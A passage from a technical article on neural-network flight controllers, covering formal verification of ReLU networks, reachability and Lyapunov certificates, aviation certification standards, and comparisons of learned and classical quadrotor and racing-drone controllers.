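A unit that may switch within the range needs an approximation, called a *relaxation*. If the unit's input z lies between a negative l and a positive u, the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines:

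α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1, and the verifier picks the one that gives the tightest result. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the controller never commands a descent faster than 2.2 m/s for errors between −2 and 2 metres, a range in which both units can switch.

| Method | Lowest command (m/s) | Highest command (m/s) | Proves the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
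| Intervals | −3.5 | 4 | No |
| Straight-line bounds with the best slopes | −2.375 | 2.5 | No |
| The same bounds after a split at e = −1 | −2 | 2.5 | Yes |
| True range | −2 | 2.5 | |

The split works because the first unit switches at −1. Below −1, both units are off and the command is exactly −2. Above it, the first unit is always on, so the verifier has to approximate only the second. *Branch and bound* automates this process. The verifier bounds each case, sets aside those it has proved and splits the rest again.

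Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network twice. Straight-line bounds take more, and splitting can take far more, since each additional unit that may switch can double the number of cases. The 96 hidden units of the PX4-sized network have 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, on-off patterns. Most units cannot switch within a small range of inputs, and a good bound settles many patterns at once, but the worst case is still possible. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that verifying a neural network is an NP-complete problem, and no known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time.

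### How far verifiers have come

For years the standard verification test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 hidden units, and the first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days. The yearly verification competition now allows 116 seconds for each question about them.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed on 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 questions (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entry that used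 straight-line bounds without branch and bound proved only 544 properties, but it also ran without a graphics processor.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, a thousand times as many as the quadrotor policy of Kunapuli and colleagues. But it classifies images, and verifiers check only how it responds to small changes in one picture, sometimes in a single pixel. A controller needs a guarantee over a wide range of positions, speeds and tilts, and many more units can switch on or off across that range than under a small change to one input.

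In one benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft, and the verifier must show that the steering command stays within a set distance of a linear formula throughout a region of states. Similarly, the two-unit controller's command lies between 1.25·e and 1.25·e + 0.75 for errors between 0 and 2 metres. Linearising a policy gives engineers its gains at one point, and a proof of this kind extends those gains to a whole region with a stated error, which classical analysis can then treat as a disturbance.

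Verifiers can have bugs too. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, yet NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the winner gave one. Some of these were counterexamples that failed the organisers' check rather than false proofs. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while a flight computer rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

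### From commands to motion

Reachability analysis follows the closed loop step by step to find where the aircraft could go, which limits on single commands do not show. The repair program ReachECO also uses this analysis. With an ordinary network, the commands vary within each set of states, so the verifier has to bound them at every step.

Small overestimates can grow at every step. Suppose the two-unit controller updates its command every 0.1 seconds and the drone immediately climbs at the commanded speed. Within a metre of the target the command is 2e, so

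e_next = e − 0.1·2e = 0.8·e

A drone that starts within 10 cm of its target is within 1.1 cm after ten steps. A verifier that bounds the error and the command separately calculates a much wider range, because it doesn't account for the fact that a drone that is too low always receives a command to climb. With the error between −10 and 10 cm and the command between −20 and 20 cm/s, the verifier calculates that the next error is between −12 and 12 cm. After ten steps, its range extends 62 cm either side of the target.

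Verifiers for closed loops therefore try to keep track of how commands depend on states. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines linear bounds on the network with polynomial formulas for the plant's motion. In the height example, keeping track of this dependence gives the exact result. It also gives a proof that a drone starting within 10 cm of its target stays within 10 cm indefinitely, because it is within 8 cm after one step and the same argument applies at every later step.

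Kresse and colleagues note that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches, so no algorithm can always give the right answer. Verifiers instead calculate sets of reachable states that are somewhat too large. If such a set includes an unsafe state but the verifier finds no real violation, it returns "unknown".

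### The largest closed loops with a proof

A second yearly competition covers these problems. In its 2026 edition, Sasaki and colleagues ran four verifiers on the same hardware. The table gives the time three of them took to prove that a network controller meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, attempted fewer problems.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
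| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Attitude of a rotating body | 6 | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | No proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | No proof | No result | No proof |

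The quadrotor is the most realistic of these examples. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 units, twice as many units as the network that Hegre and colleagues flew on PX4. Along each axis, the drone starts up to 0.4 m from the origin and moves at up to 0.4 m/s. Over five seconds, the network must bring it to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 m and keep it there. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach found a proof only after its developers narrowed the starting range of all six positions and velocities by a factor of 100.

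The proof still leaves out much of real flight. Every drone in the starting set is perfectly level and not rotating, and the model has no wind, sensor noise or motor lag. The network also acts only ten times a second, so the verifier follows 50 steps over five seconds. At the 500 Hz of the Crazyflie's rate loop, it would have to follow 2,500. A faster controller can be harder to verify. One that balances a pole on a cart updates every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps, and CORA could prove the requirement only after CORA's developers cut the starting range to 40% in each of the four dimensions. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most verifiers fail on this problem because of the high control frequency.

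Verifying spacecraft docking remains an unsolved problem even though the plant is linear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the docking point. Simulated flights look stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA calculates grows too large to be useful. However, ReachECO did certify cell-based controllers for a version of this task.

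Timing assumptions can reverse a verification result, as they do for the classical rate loop. Three verifiers proved that a network controlling a single pendulum meets its requirement when the network updates every 0.05 seconds. The tool immrax models the network as acting continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails the requirement.

All the controllers in this competition have fewer than a thousand units, and the list of solved problems hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The most notable progress was in speed. JuliaReach's developers rewrote part of their software and cut the double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. Finding a fault is much easier than proving there is none. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took less than seven seconds to show that a network flying a simulated aeroplane, which also has 12 state variables, breaks its limits.

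### Energy-like certificates

An engineer can also use a *Lyapunov function* V to prove stability without following the motion step by step. V assigns each state a number, similar to energy, that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V always decreases while the controller runs, the plant must approach the target.

For the height controller, let V = e², and assume again that the drone climbs at the commanded speed, this time with continuous updates. Then e′ = −π(e), and

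V′ = −2·e·π(e)

The controller commands a climb whenever the drone is too low and a descent whenever it is too high, so the error e and the command π(e) always have the same sign. V therefore falls until the error is zero. This argument covers every starting height and all future time, whereas most reachability proofs cover a few seconds from a small set of starting states.

For most plants, nobody can write down a suitable V. Researchers therefore train a second network to serve as V, and a verifier checks that V decreases at every state in some region, usually all states where V is below a limit c. A plant that starts in this region cannot leave it, because leaving would require V to rise. The training needs no guarantee, since the verifier checks the result.

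VNN-COMP includes such a problem for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The verifier must show that V decreases throughout ring-shaped regions between two values of V. So that standard tools can check this, the benchmark's designers replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network, which lets the controller, plant and V form one network. The proof applies to that approximation of the quadrotor. To extend it to the equations of motion, an engineer would have to bound the approximation's error and show that V still decreases despite this error.

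Another benchmark, cersyve, concerns *safety certificates*, functions that mark out a set of safe states. The verifier checks, over the whole bounded state space, that every marked state obeys the safety constraint and that the controller never takes the plant from a marked state to an unmarked one. The tasks have two to six state variables.

### Which parts of a proof survive a change

A proof about a neural network applies only to its exact weights. If an engineer changes any of them, the proof no longer applies, even if its conclusion is still true. How much of the proof the engineer can reuse depends on which inputs now produce different commands and how much those commands differ.

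Two of the earlier edits to the height controller differ in how much of the proof they preserve. If the engineer changes the second weight from −1.5 to −2, the command changes only when the drone is more than a metre too low. The Lyapunov argument still holds for all other states. In the changed region the new command is always 2 m/s, which is still a climb, so V still falls and one extra line completes the proof. If the engineer instead lowers the final offset from −2 to −2.5, every command changes. A drone that is 10 cm too low now receives a command to descend at 0.3 m/s, so V rises and the proof fails. The failed proof reflects a real fault, since this edit leaves the drone 25 cm too low.

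In a network with several layers, a unit is often active over much of the state space, so editing one of its weights is usually more like the second case than the first.

An old certificate can still be useful if the commands have changed only slightly. Suppose no command changes by more than 0.1 m/s. V must then still fall wherever the old command was stronger than 0.1 m/s, which is everywhere more than 5 cm from the target. The old V therefore proves that the drone comes within 5 cm, whatever the new weights are. This argument requires a proof that the old and new networks never differ by more than 0.1 m/s. The standard file format for verification questions used to allow only one network per question. According to Ladner and colleagues, the version released in 2026 allows several, so engineers can now run this comparison on any verifier that supports that version.

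Engineers can also prepare for a change by proving a property for a range of weights. For errors between 1 and 3 metres, the height controller commands a climb of 2 to 3 m/s for every value of its second weight between −2 and −1.5. Engineers can later adjust the weight within that range without proving this property again, just as any k below 78.5 keeps the rate loop stable. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can analyse ranges of weights. But allowing every weight in a deep network to vary would widen the bounds at each layer, and retraining may move the weights outside the range the proof covers.

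In reachability analysis, the sets calculated for times before a repair first affects a command remain valid, so ReachECO does not always have to start again. This saves the most computation when the repair applies to a few cells that the plant enters late. An edit to an ordinary network may change the first command, and the analysis then has to start over.

| Change | Classical rate loop | Network controller |
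|---|---|---|
| One number edited | Recalculate k·τ and check the outer loops | Recheck every state in which the edit can alter a command |
| All numbers retuned or retrained | The same | Look for a new proof, or rerun the check with the old V |
| Heavier payload, same controller | Recalculate k, then k·τ | Limits on commands still hold, but reachable sets and Lyapunov checks need repeating |

Repeating a proof need not take long. CORA's quadrotor proof took 33 seconds, while Kunapuli and colleagues needed about half an hour to train a policy. The greater difficulty is that nobody can predict how a new attempt will go. The competition's two obstacle-avoiding controllers have the same layers and task and differ only in their training, yet CORA took about 180 times as long on one as on the other, and JuliaReach could verify only one. An engineer who retrains a verified network may get another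 quick proof, a slow one or the answer "unknown". The robustly trained controller was easier for all three verifiers to handle, so choosing a training method with verification in mind improves the chances of a quick, successful proof.

### Approval in aviation

Aircraft makers must convince a regulator as well as themselves, and for software they usually follow DO-178C, a standard built around *traceability*. The developer writes requirements for the software, refines them until a programmer can code from them, and records the links between requirements, code and tests. A reviewer can then pick any line of code and find the requirement it serves, or pick a requirement and find its code and tests.

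A cascaded controller fits this scheme well. A requirement that the aircraft reach a new roll angle without overshoot leads to a damping ratio of 1, then to gains of ka = 5 and kr = 20, and to two lines of code that multiply by them. In a learned policy, engineers can easily trace the code that multiplies inputs by weights to a requirement to run the network, but they can't trace any of the 138,244 numbers in Kunapuli and colleagues' policy to a requirement about overshoot. Developers following DO-178C also measure how much of the code their tests execute. A single pass through a network executes nearly all of its code, so engineers learn little from full coverage about how the aircraft will fly.

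*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) says machine learning breaks with earlier practice in that its functions are "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements". Two standards bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, had already concluded in a joint report that existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*.

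SAE and EUROCAE are writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). It is still a draft, and the working group's page gives a target of 31 December 2026 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*). A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, the method used to train most of the quadrotor policies described here, is due by 30 June 2027.

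The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is at a similar stage. Its first proposed rules for AI, published in November 2025, deal with systems that assist people or work alongside them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning but leave reinforcement learning for later. A policy trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, therefore falls outside the proposal, even if it gives the same commands as the network that Ferede and colleagues trained with supervised learning to imitate computed trajectories.

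Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released a new draft of its concept paper on AI and accepted comments on it until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", including operations with no human user present.

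Companies can seek approval for autonomous aircraft under existing rules, with special arrangements for the learned parts. Merlin is developing a system to fly an aeroplane from take-off to touchdown. In August 2026, New Zealand's regulator reviewed and passed the company's software testing for the flight-control computer and for a system that interprets spoken instructions from air traffic control. Ryan (2026), in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*, explains that the company and the regulator also agreed what evidence the machine learning would need for language processing in the communication system. The product as a whole does not yet have final certification.

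Military test flights can go ahead with a human pilot as the safeguard. In July 2026, the US defence research agency DARPA announced that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 fighter in flight tests in Florida (DARPA, 2026). Engineers had added a kit that connects the agent to the jet's flight controls and left its core software unchanged. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can switch between human and AI control.

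This arrangement lets engineers test a controller before anyone has proved it safe, provided that the pilot can notice a fault and recover in time. A pilot can realistically do this when the controller chooses a poor heading or gradually loses height, but not when the fault is in a fast inner loop. If the gain of the rate loop with a 20 ms delay rose from 20 to 100 per second, its oscillations would double in size about every 0.08 seconds, and the aircraft could be out of control before the pilot reached the switch.

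## What performance do learned controllers offer in return?

Engineers accept a controller that is hard to edit and verify mainly because they expect it to fly better, especially near the motors' limits. This is hard to test because researchers often compare a carefully trained network with a less carefully tuned classical controller. Kunapuli and colleagues tried to remove this imbalance, working entirely in simulation with an ordinary quadrotor and one carrying a rigid arm whose tip has to follow a target.

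### Three imbalances in earlier comparisons

The researchers examined four papers that tested a learned quadrotor controller against a classical one. In all four, the learned controller was optimised for the task's objective, but the classical controller's gains were not. In one, the learned controller was also trained on the kind of path used in the test and had better information about the path ahead.

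Kunapuli and colleagues optimised both controllers for the same reward. For the classical controller, an automatic tuner tried sets of gains, used the results to estimate how the reward depends on the gains, and chose the next set to try.

The imbalance in training data exists because engineers usually tune gains near hover, where a mistake is unlikely to break the aircraft, and then keep those gains for fast flight. The researchers instead tuned the gains on the same curves that the network trained on.

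Knowledge of the coming trajectory matters because a classical controller can use the target's own acceleration. The controller computes the acceleration that the thrust must supply as

a = Kp·e + Kv·e′ + g + a_target

where e is the position error, g cancels gravity and a_target is called the *feedforward* term. Suppose the target circles at 2 rad/s with a radius of one metre, so that it accelerates at 4 m/s². With Kp = 16 and Kv = 8, a drone without the last term stays 20 cm from the target, because only an error can make it turn. With the term, and an exact model, the error dies out. Many earlier implementations left the term out or put an integral term in its place. In the new comparison, both controllers received the target's next ten positions and headings.

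The table gives the root-mean-square position error for the quadrotor with an arm, over 1,000 trials per controller. The target followed smooth looping curves.

| Conditions | Classical | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Same objective, data and trajectory information | 0.136 m | 0.118 m |
| Gains tuned by hand | 0.167 m | Not feasible |
| Optimised for hovering | 0.153 m | 0.172 m |
| No information about the coming trajectory | 0.318 m | 0.406 m |
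| Integral term instead of feedforward | 0.350 m | |

Trajectory information makes by far the largest difference. The classical controller's error is 2.7 times the learned controller's when only the learned controller has this information, and 15% larger when both have it. An integral term is a poor substitute, probably in part because it builds up slowly while a circling target's acceleration keeps changing direction.

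### Following a moving target

With all three imbalances removed, the best controllers of each kind performed as follows:

| | Quadrotor, learned | Quadrotor, classical | With arm, learned | With arm, classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position error | 0.119 m | 0.158 m | 0.118 m | 0.136 m |
| Heading error | 16° | 28° | 28° | 23° |
| Average reward (maximum 15) | 14.2 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.8 |

Kunapuli and colleagues found that the classical controller earned more reward on a quadrotor with an arm, but the learned controller earned more on a plain quadrotor. Their results therefore support their conclusion that the classical controller earns more reward only for the quadrotor with an arm. On their project page, they say more cautiously that there is no clear winner.

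The 4 cm difference in average error on the plain quadrotor is too large to be chance over 1,000 trials, but it depends on how long each trial lasts. The drone started each trial up to half a metre off target along each axis. The learned controller closed this gap faster but then kept a small steady error, while the classical controller's median error went to zero.

For example, suppose a classical controller's error shrinks from 50 cm to zero with a time constant of 0.4 s, while a learned controller's error shrinks twice as fast but stops at 2 cm. Over five seconds, the learned controller has the lower root-mean-square error, at 8 cm compared with 10 cm. Over 100 seconds, the classical controller has the lower error, at 2.2 cm compared with 2.6 cm.

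The classical controller's errors also varied far more between trials, with a standard deviation of 0.20 m against 0.05 m. Some of the curves may have been impossible to follow, because the most extreme required a vertical acceleration of 18 m/s², almost twice that of gravity, and an upright quadrotor cannot accelerate downwards faster than gravity pulls it.

The classical controller reached zero error only because the software had the drone's exact mass. With an unknown payload, the controller would need an integral term.

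### Catching a ball

The learned controller's faster start matters most when the quadrotor has little time. In a second simulated test, the quadrotor had to catch thrown balls with the tip of its arm. The researchers used controllers optimised for hovering from a distant start. One network received the position of the arm's tip, while a second network and the classical controller received only the position of the centre of mass.

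| Time to catch | Learned, arm tip | Learned, centre of mass | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 s | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| 1.09 s | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| 1.53 s | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| 1.99 s | 99% | 94% | 97% |

The classical controller did as well as the networks when it had two seconds, but it missed at least half of the balls when it had less time. The second network also clearly beat it at the three shorter times, so the choice of measured point does not explain the difference. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the classical controller's nested structure causes the gap.

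Another likely cause is that its commands are proportional to the error. To move one metre and stop within 0.79 s, a drone needs only 6.4 m/s² if it accelerates for half the time and brakes for the other half. A linear position loop without overshoot commands its largest acceleration at the start and then tapers off. To cover 95% of the metre in the same time, it would have to start at about 36 m/s², which means tilting the drone by 75°.

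Engineers have classical remedies for this, such as ArduPilot's square-root curve or a planned path with feedforward. The test included neither, so it shows that the learned controller has a large advantage over a well-tuned fixed-gain controller, but not how much of that advantage a planner would remove.

### Physics missing from training

The simulated drones in these tests could produce any allowed thrust instantly. In another test, Kunapuli and colleagues added motor lag and limits on each motor, and flew controllers optimised with and without these effects.

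| Controller | Optimised on | Reward in the realistic test | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Simple physics | 2.9 | 0.856 m |
| Learned | Realistic physics | 13.1 | 0.164 m |
| Classical | Simple physics | 12.7 | 0.234 m |
| Classical | Realistic physics | 12.6 | 0.183 m |

The network trained on simple physics had probably learned to switch between extreme commands, which works only if the motors respond instantly. A motor with a 50 ms time constant moves only a third of the way to a new command in one 20 ms control step. The classical law could not switch this way, so leaving motor lag out of the model reduced its performance much less.

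The learned controller does only slightly better in the realistic test, by half a point of reward and 2 cm of error. An engineer who leaves the motors out of the simulator would lose far more than that by choosing the network. But this failure is easy to catch before any flight by testing in a better simulator.

When mass, inertia and thrust varied by up to 20%, the best learned controller's reward fell from 14.2 to 13.6, while the best classical controller's fell from 13.4 to 12.2. Varying these quantities during optimisation helped the learned controller slightly and the classical one hardly at all, since eight gains leave little room to adapt. These rewards suggest that the learned controller is more robust, although Kunapuli and colleagues say the opposite on their project page.

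### PX4's neural mode in flight

Real flights would give stronger evidence than simulation, and PX4 makes it convenient to compare learned and classical controllers on one aircraft. Hegre and colleagues had their network steer a quadrotor around a square, and they report similar tracking in simulation and reality, with positions and velocities agreeing well. The motor commands differed more, which they attribute to poor estimates of the motors' time constants.

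They did not measure the standard cascade on the same square, so the flights do not show which controller flies better.

### Racing against optimal control

In drone racing, a quadrotor has to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible, so its motors are often at their limits. The main classical method is *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a program uses a model of the drone to calculate the best sequence of commands for the next few moments and applies the first one, many times a second.

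*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned policy from the University of Zurich with two controllers of this type. One tracked a precomputed trajectory that specified where the drone should be at each moment. The other, called *contouring control*, followed a path but set its own timing. The table gives lap times and success rates.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned |
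|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with a simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Simulator with realistic aerodynamics | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The classical controllers were faster when their model was nearly right, but they failed when it was wrong. Earlier researchers had made these controllers reliable by flying more slowly. Trajectory tracking with reduced thrust succeeded every time at 6.12 s per lap, and a cautious version of contouring control averaged 5.8 s.

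Song and colleagues then looked for the reason. When they trained a network to track the same trajectory as the MPC, with the same penalties, it tracked less accurately, and both failed under realistic aerodynamics. When they instead rewarded a network for progress towards the next gate, it passed every gate, even without randomised training. This reward was

r = (previous distance to gate) − (present distance to gate) − 0.01·‖ω‖

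where ω is the rotation rate. The learned controller thus owed its success to a better objective, and reinforcement learning was no better than MPC at optimising a given one.

A planned trajectory makes a controller easier to interpret but can limit its performance. An engineer can plot the trajectory against the actual flight, but it also commits the drone to a path that may have become impossible, for example because the battery voltage has dropped. A policy without a planned trajectory can take any line that still leads through the gate.

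An expert had tuned the contouring controller by hand at the track, so it was a strong baseline, though not the best classical controller possible. *MPCC++* (2024) describes an improved version that keeps the predicted flight inside a safe corridor and requires it to end in a state from which the drone can continue safely. This version matched the lap times of the best learned policy and completed every real flight. It also gives engineers an intuitive way to trade speed for safety. Its main drawback is that the drone must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which may be too much computation for a small onboard computer.

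Researchers still disagree about which approach is ahead. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) describes contouring control as more consistent over repeated real flights, with comparable lap times. *Race to Recovery* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach to driving and flying at the limit. Two of its main examples are a policy for a car-racing game and Zurich's earlier racing drone, Swift. Both are famous for beating humans, which is little evidence of how they would perform against *MPCC++*.

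### Switching controllers during a competition

A team from TU Wien switched from MPC to a learned policy days before a drone race in Abu Dhabi in January 2026. Every team had the same drone, with one camera and no external tracking. According to Klimont, in *A2RL Season 2 @ UMEX 2026*, the team's best lap with MPC took 9.4 s. Its first stable policy took about 11 s, but later policies soon reached 8.6 s and finally 7.8 s.

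This was not a controlled test, because the team stopped tuning its MPC when it switched to a learned policy. It switched because the MPC failed at higher speeds, in ways that varied with the speed and the shape of the path, and the team expected fixing this to take weeks. Training a new policy took about an hour and a half. Near the limits of the aircraft, retraining a network can therefore be quicker than retuning a classical controller, even though nobody can say what the network's weights mean.

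Because its policies had no adjustable speed setting, the TU Wien team trained several, from slow and safe to fast and risky, and chose one for each race. Two rival teams in its group used model predictive control (MPC). One was slower but very consistent, while the other had flown faster laps than TU Wien's drone but often crashed.

### Racing against human champions

The best-known racing results don't include a classical opponent. In April 2025, a drone from TU Delft won an earlier race in the Abu Dhabi series and then a knockout tournament against human champions. TU Delft points out that this race took place at an outside competition, while Zurich's first victory over champions took place in a flight laboratory. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the work appeared in *Science Robotics* in October 2026.

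*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural-network controller with three layers of 64 units that sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The drone completed two laps in 16.56 s and reached 28 m/s. The researchers argue that removing the inner control loops helps because those loops behave unpredictably when the motors saturate.

The fastest networks were less dependable. The team's slowest competition network succeeded in 88% of 43 flights, while the one that won the main time trial succeeded in five of seven. Both of the winner's crashes came from an overloaded accelerometer, so the fault was in state estimation rather than the policy. In the final against a human, neither side recorded a finishing time.

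In Zurich's latest work, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced a learned policy against a five-time Swiss champion on identical drones. The policy's best time for three laps was 16.07 s, and the champion's was 17.11 s. When three drones flown by the policy raced the champion together, they completed 92% of the course on average, compared with 58% for the champion. The policy had exact positions from a motion-capture system, while the champion flew by video.

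Performance again depended on training conditions. In simulated four-drone races, drones whose policies had trained alone had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate, because identical policies steered them along the same line. Training against varied opponents prevented most of these collisions and added only 0.03 s to the average lap.

### Where the advantage is real

How much each result supports the case for learning depends on the opponent:

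| Comparison | Classical opponent | Was it well tuned? |
|---|---|---|
| Kunapuli and colleagues, moving target | Position and attitude loops | Yes, with the same reward and information |
| Kunapuli and colleagues, ball catching | The same loops | Yes, but without a planned path |
| Song and colleagues | Two forms of MPC | Partly, with the contouring controller tuned by an expert |
| *MPCC++* | Improved contouring control | Yes, by its developers |
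| Klimont | The team's own MPC | Partly, until time ran out |
| Hegre and colleagues | None | |
| Bahnam and colleagues; Geles and colleagues | None in a controlled test | |

For hovering, inspection and other slow or precise flight, the evidence shows no reason for an engineer to give up a classical controller's adjustable gains. The classical controller ends closer to its target, and an incomplete simulator harms its performance less.

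Learned control has a clear advantage when the drone must correct a large error within about a second and nobody has planned a path for it. In racing, it clearly beats older forms of MPC, but it has not been shown to produce faster laps than the best classical controller. It can still fly a racing drone nearly optimally on a processor too small to run MPC, and engineers can train a new controller within hours when the track or the desired speed changes. They have to retrain for each track because racing policies often crash immediately on one they weren't trained on.

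## Can a learned controller keep parts an engineer can adjust?

Engineers can use a network for only part of a controller, or train a network first and then replace it with something readable. Researchers have tried four main designs, two of which use a PD loop or formula. PD control is PID control without the integral term.

| Design | What training sets | What an engineer can still change | What the engineer gives up |
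|---|---|---|---|
| A network chooses the gains of a classical controller | The rule that picks the gains | The range allowed for each gain | Gains that stay the same during a flight |
| A network adds a correction to a PID command | The correction, and often the PID gains as well | The PID gains and the maximum correction | Gains that determine the response on their own |
| A policy sends targets to PD loops | The targets | The gains of the loops | The usual link between gain and stiffness |
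| A tree, a formula or a short program replaces the network | The rules and their numbers | Every rule and number | Some performance, and sometimes smooth commands |

### A network that chooses the gains

A fixed set of gains is a compromise between slow and fast flight. In *TACO*, Sanghvi, Folk and colleagues (2025) tuned the eight gains of a simulated Crazyflie's classical controller separately for four courses of similar shape and increasing speed, then flew every set on every course. The gains tuned for the slowest course gave an average error of 1.2 cm there but 75 cm on the fastest. Those tuned for the fastest course reduced the error there to 28 cm but raised it to 8.7 cm on the slowest.

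TACO chooses new gains for a drone's classical controller every half second. It uses a neural network that never commands the motors itself but predicts how well a given set of gains would perform over the next second. From the gains, the drone's current motion and the path ahead, the network predicts measures that include tracking errors and control effort. Sanghvi and colleagues trained it on eight million short simulated flights. During a flight, a search program uses the network to evaluate many random sets of gains, then small variations of the best ones, and passes the best set found to the classical controller.

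The next table gives average tracking errors over 50 simulated courses of each kind. The averages exclude failed flights; the number of failures is in brackets.

| Controller | Smooth courses | Harder smooth courses | Zigzags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned gains | 0.44 m (5) | 0.80 m (11) | 0.47 m (1) |
| Gains tuned for each course, then fixed | 0.20 m | 0.40 m (1) | 0.33 m |
| TACO | 0.18 m | 0.30 m (1) | 0.28 m |
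| Model predictive control | 0.19 m | 0.21 m (3) | 0.13 m |

Gains that stay fixed for a whole course achieve most of TACO's improvement over hand tuning: 24 of 26 cm on the smooth courses and 40 of 50 cm on the harder ones. However, finding the fixed gains took about 45 minutes of computing for each set of 50 courses and required knowing the whole course in advance. TACO takes about 20 ms each time it chooses gains. On a real Crazyflie, it reduced the average error by 5 cm compared with hand-tuned gains, mainly by holding height better.

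An engineer can log TACO's eight gains, and at any instant they have the same meaning as in an ordinary controller. But Sanghvi and colleagues acknowledge that the gains TACO sets in flight are hard to interpret simply, because the best values depend on each other, on the drone's state and on the path. TACO also doesn't always set the best gains available. On the fastest course, the gains it set for that course gave an error of 34 cm, while those it set for the next slower course gave 31 cm.

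The formulas for natural frequency and damping are also less useful when gains change this often. A position loop with a natural frequency of 4 rad/s takes 1.6 seconds to complete a swing, so TACO can change its gains three times during each one. As in gain scheduling, these quick changes can themselves make a drone's swings grow.

If an engineer raises one of the gains by hand, the next search overwrites it. The engineer can instead narrow the search range or change how heavily the search weighs effort against tracking error. These weights resemble reward coefficients, but changing them doesn't require retraining, because the network predicts effort and tracking error separately and the search combines them afterwards. A new weight takes effect within half a second.

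In *Differentiable Reinforcement Learning for Path Tracking by an Agile Fish-Like Robot*, Chivkula, Loya and colleagues (2026) trained a network that outputs new PID gains at every control step. Their swimming robot is 25 cm long and has one PID controller for steering and another for speed. The researchers limited each of the six gains to a fixed range and penalised large gains and rapid changes during training.

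The resulting gains vary smoothly enough to explain. On a winding path in simulation, the proportional and integral steering gains rose in the tighter curves, while the derivative gain fell slightly because, according to the researchers, strong damping would resist the required turn. On a circular path, the gains settled to nearly constant values, but a plot showed a jump after about 7.5 seconds. The researchers traced this to a software quirk that makes the heading error jump by a full turn when the heading passes 180°.

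In a pool, the robot traced the letters I, R, O and S with typical path errors of 1 to 12 cm. These tests did not include a controller with fixed gains. Since the gains stayed close to their averages on the winding path, fixed gains might have done nearly as well.

A logged gain can still mislead when the network that sets it also receives the error as an input. Suppose the steering gain is 0.4 + 0.5·|e|, where e is the heading error in radians. At an error of 0.4, the logged gain is 0.6. For positive errors the command is 0.4·e + 0.5·e², so its slope at that point is 0.4 + e = 0.8. The rudder therefore responds to a small extra error a third more strongly than it would with a fixed gain of 0.6. To find the true local gain, the engineer has to differentiate the whole controller, as with any other network.

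Whatever the network's weights are, the PID structure keeps the proportional term at zero when the error is zero. With a gain between 0 and 1, that term also never steers the wrong way. In the two-unit height controller, by contrast, changing a single weight could make the drone sink when it was already on target.

### A learned correction to a PID command

A *residual* is a learned correction that the software adds to the command of an existing controller:

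u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt + ρ

The network computes ρ, which the designer limits to the range from −ρ_max to ρ_max. If the network's output weights start at zero, the controller initially behaves exactly like the original PID controller, so training starts from a working controller.

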